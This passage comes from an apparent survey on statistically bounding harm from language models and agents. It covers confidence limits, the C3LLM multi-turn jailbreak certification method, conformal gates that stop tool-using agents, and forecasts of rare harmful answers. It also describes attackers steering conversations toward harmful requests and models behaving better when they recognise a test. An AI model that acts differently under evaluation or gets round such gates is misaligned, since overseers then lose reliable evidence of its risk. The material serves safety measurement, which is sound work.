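because −ln 0.05 is about 3. With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below about 3/n. This formula gives the limit of 0.29% for Baheri and Wei's 1,050 clean runs. A claim of less than one in a million needs about three million clean runs. If a run takes a minute, that is almost six years on one machine or three weeks on 100. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

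If k of the n runs cause harm, testers usually compute a Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer harmful runs would have a probability of only 2.5%:

∑ᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The lower limit is the value at which k or more harmful runs would have a probability of 2.5%, or zero if k = 0. The interval contains the true rate with at least 95% confidence. A tester who needs only an upper limit can put 0.05 on the right-hand side, which for k = 0 gives the formula for clean runs.

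Small samples give only loose upper limits on the error rate. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which tests when a language model should decline to answer, reports upper limits of 7% for no errors in 41 cases and 13% for none in 22. With larger samples, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports upper limits of 2.1% for one error in 261 cases and 1.4% for one in 409.

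The formulas require independent runs. If a tester runs each of 100 tasks ten times, and the task alone determines whether harm occurs, nine of the ten runs of each task add no information. If no run causes harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is therefore 3%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent runs would give.

Choosing an agent by its test record also makes that record weaker evidence. An agent that causes harm in 3% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without causing any. If developers test 20 such agents, there is a 62% chance that at least one will have a clean record. They therefore need fresh runs of the agent they choose. They also need fresh runs after every repair, because the earlier ones tested a different agent.

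### Certifying risk over conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, apply Clopper–Pearson intervals to conversations in which a user seeks help with cybercrime or with chemical or biological weapons. Their method, C3LLM, starts from 68 harmful requests. For each one, language models write 100 related but less harmful questions, for example about a historical figure connected with the subject. C3LLM links questions that are similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. It then draws conversations of five questions in one of four ways:

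- It picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak, a text meant to override the model's refusals, before 20% of them.
- It walks from question to question along the links.
- It walks along the links but ends at a question close to the harmful request.
- It adapts the walk, tending to move towards the harmful request after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

GPT-4o judges whether the tested model gave catastrophic help. The table shows median 95% intervals across the 40 cybercrime requests, with 50 conversations for each request and method.

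| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Adaptive walk |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The results depend strongly on how C3LLM samples the conversations. For gpt-oss-120b, the two intervals don't overlap. The adaptive walk raised the risk for the models that refuse more often, while jailbreaks worked better against DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large.

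Fifty conversations can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because even if none of them produces harmful help, the upper limit on the true rate is 7.1%, as it is for Nova Premier. Each interval also has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so up to about 80 of the 1,632 intervals (68 requests × four methods × six models) could be wrong.

The tests also show that single-answer testing can miss much of the risk in conversations. Wang and colleagues asked each model the same questions one at a time and measured the share of catastrophic answers. For Claude Sonnet 4, the lower limit for conversations exceeded this share by more than 5 percentage points in 95 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime request and sampling method. Models often refused a harmful question when it was asked alone but answered it during a conversation, even when the other questions were not directly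 related to it.

The bounds cover only conversations that C3LLM could have drawn. An attacker may write questions outside the set of 100 or respond to the content of an answer, whereas the adaptive walk responds only to refusals. Conversations may also be longer, and in a test on one request, lengthening them to as many as nine questions generally raised the risk for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude. The bounds also do not show how often ordinary users receive such help, because nobody knows how often those users hold conversations like these. *Lumos* (2025) describes a programming language for specifying the distributions that conversations are drawn from, so that readers can at least inspect what a bound covers.

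### A guarantee for the whole task

C3LLM measures the risk of a fixed model, whereas conformal prediction can adjust a system until its failure rate meets a target. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction in KnowNo, a planner that decides when a robot should ask a person for help.

At each step, a language model proposes several actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps the actions whose probability reaches a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses from the remaining actions, or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

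The guarantee for the whole task comes from how Ren and colleagues set the threshold. They collect example tasks, mark the correct action at every step, and give each task one score, the lowest probability the model gave to any correct action. If the correct actions in a task received probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, the task scores 0.4, and any threshold up to 0.4 keeps the correct action available at every step.

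Suppose there are scores for 99 tasks and the threshold is the tenth-lowest. If a new task comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. The correct action therefore has at least a 90% chance of staying available at every step, however the steps depend on each other. A union bound over ten steps would need a failure rate of 1% at each step to give the same guarantee.

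This argument requires the tasks to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change any probabilities. The steps within a task don't need to be exchangeable. The robot's actions affect what it observes later, but the example tasks already include those effects because they record what happens after each correct action. As in imitation learning, the system encounters situations like those in the examples until its first mistake.

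The 90% figure is an average over all the sets of 99 tasks that engineers might have collected. Ren and colleagues use 400 tasks and a slightly stricter calculation to be 99% sure that the guarantee holds for their particular set. Labelling 400 multi-step tasks took about four hours.

In one test of KnowNo, a robot arm sorted food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. The target success rate was 75%. The robot completed 74% of 50 trials and asked for help in 92%. Without help, it completed 38%. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the person, and the proof assumes that the person answers correctly.

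The proof also assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In an office kitchen, a robot with a target of 85% chose correctly in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks.

### Choosing when to stop an agent

KnowNo's guarantee concerns task completion. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, use a similar calculation to limit harm by tool-using agents. A simple formula scores the risk of each proposed call, and a gate ends the run before the first call that scores above a threshold. To choose the threshold, engineers replay n recorded runs and count those in which harm would have occurred before the gate stopped them. They take the highest threshold for which

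(1 + number of harmful runs) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the acceptable risk. The added 1 treats the next run as harmful, since its outcome is still unknown. If new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, the probability of harm is at most α, again as an average over possible sets of recorded runs.

With 492 recorded runs and an α of 5%, the gate may let through at most 23 harmful runs. Even if it lets none through, the lowest α the calculation allows is 1/493, or about 0.2%.

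Yu and colleagues also show why the calculation should count harmful runs rather than harmful calls. A run of 20 calls with one leak has a harmful-call rate of 5%, so a 5% limit on that rate would permit every such run. In tests on AgentDojo, they calibrated one gate on the rate of harmful calls. With that gate, as many runs caused harm as with no gate at three of the four reported settings (13.3% at two settings and 22.5% at the third). Gates calibrated on whole runs kept the average share of harmful runs within the chosen limit, but at strict limits they stopped almost every run, especially with one of the two language models. The software that decided which runs were harmful has not been independently checked for errors.

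### When the agent changes the data

A replay matches a live run only if the gate does nothing before it stops the agent. If the gate first issues a warning or prompts another attempt, the agent's later calls may change. Yu and colleagues note that engineers then need recordings made with those warnings in place.

Other people's reactions cause a similar problem. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car that plans a route past a pedestrian. The planner predicts the pedestrian's path and adds a margin that should contain the real path in 90% of runs. Engineers calculate this margin from the prediction errors in recorded runs. But the new margin changes the planner's route, and the pedestrian reacts differently to the new route, so the recorded errors no longer apply.

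In the simulation, methods that kept their first margin eventually failed to contain the pedestrian's path in almost every run. Recalculating the margin after each change of route also failed almost completely at first, but recovered once the margin settled. When a pedestrian leaves the margin, the proof that the car avoids collisions no longer applies, though the car doesn't necessarily hit them.

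Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues restore the guarantee by starting with a margin known to be large enough. After each set of 1,000 runs, they calculate a new margin and add the largest shift in the pedestrian's path that the next route could cause. This kept the pedestrian within the margin at the target rate while the margin shrank to 0.78. The methods that kept their first margin used about 0.54, which was too small. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar correction for controllers that use control barrier functions.

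The repair requires a limit on how strongly pedestrians react, which is part of the environment model that testing was meant to avoid. Nobody has such a limit for the colleagues, customers and attackers who respond to a language agent.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) instead limits how far a new policy may depart from one known to be safe. If the new policy never makes any action more than three times as likely as the safe policy does, then in a single decision it can cause harm at most three times as often. The method uses records of the safe policy to calculate the largest allowed ratio, and enforces it by rejecting some of the new policy's proposed actions.

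This works only if the environment responds to each action as it did before, so it wouldn't solve the problem with the pedestrian. Long runs are also difficult, because the ratios multiply. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 50 calls, a particular run can become 117 times as likely.

### Runs that end well after a bad step

A test that scores only the final state can miss harm that occurred earlier in the run. If an agent shares a confidential file with outsiders and later withdraws the link, the final state shows no leak, although someone may have copied the file while the link was active.

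In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often runs reach the correct result despite earlier errors. They replayed each run call by call and checked whether the tool existed, the arguments were valid and the current state allowed the call. In one setup, GPT-5.4 followed an unchecked plan on 200 tasks from the benchmark BFCL-v3. It reached the correct result in 94% of them, but only 47% of its runs contained no invalid call, so at least 47% succeeded despite an invalid call. When a language model checked the plan before the agent began, the share of runs without an invalid call rose to 94%.

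These figures don't measure harm, because the tool often rejects an invalid call before it does any damage. To measure harm, a test has to record harmful events when they happen and still count them even if the agent later repairs the damage. Yu and colleagues keep a list of harmful events that later calls can't shorten. It includes confidential data reaching an outside recipient and payments that an attacker requested.

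### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Few testers can do three million runs, and even if that many runs show no failures, there may still be a real danger. For example, three million random simulations of ACAS Xu with converging altitudes would probably have produced no collisions.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from small tests. A question that a model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance for every question in the test, then extrapolate from the ten highest values.

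They assume that, if p is the highest chance among n questions, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor for every tenfold increase in n. For example, if the highest chance is one in a million among 100 questions and one in 10,000 among 1,000, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two-thirds twice more gives a highest chance of 0.2% among 10,000 questions and 1.7% among 100,000.

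To test their forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely four Claude models were to produce one specific harmful sentence. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 questions to predict the result for 90,000. But the average error over all forecasts was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

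In a smaller experiment, any answer containing a key piece of the instructions counted. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest chance would exceed 50%.

These forecasts can warn developers about failures that have not yet occurred, but they don't give an upper limit with a stated confidence. The largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular service receives billions of requests. The experiments also covered only single answers. To apply the method to an agent, testers would have to repeat each task many times to estimate the chance that it leads to harm.

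### Differences between testing and use

Jones and colleagues assume that the questions a model gets in use come from the same source as the test questions, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. But an attacker can keep trying and reuse what works. If one conversation in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore have to estimate how many attempts an attacker can make, as well as the success rate per attempt.

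Test environments can differ from real ones in their tools as well as their users. A real mail server delays or loses some messages, but a simulated one may deliver them all immediately. An agent that resends a payment request when it gets no reply may then never show this fault in the simulation. A test environment's isolation can also fail, as when a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's test systems to the internet. For these reasons, engineers have to compare the simulated tools with the real ones before applying test results to actual use.

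A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of the test runs and never causes harm in those, but otherwise behaves as it does in use. If its rate of harm in use is p, its rate in the test is only (1 − r)p. The limit from n clean runs is then

p < 3 / ((1 − r)n).

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 1,050 clean runs support a limit no lower than 2.9%. If it recognises all of them, they support no limit. When Anthropic investigated the break-ins, it found that models do reason about whether their surroundings are real, but testers rarely know what fraction of tests a model recognises. Recognition may also be most common in the tests that matter most, because an obvious temptation to cause harm can suggest to the model that it is being tested.

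Counting failures in actual use avoids both the simulated tools and the recognisable tests, but every failure then does real damage.
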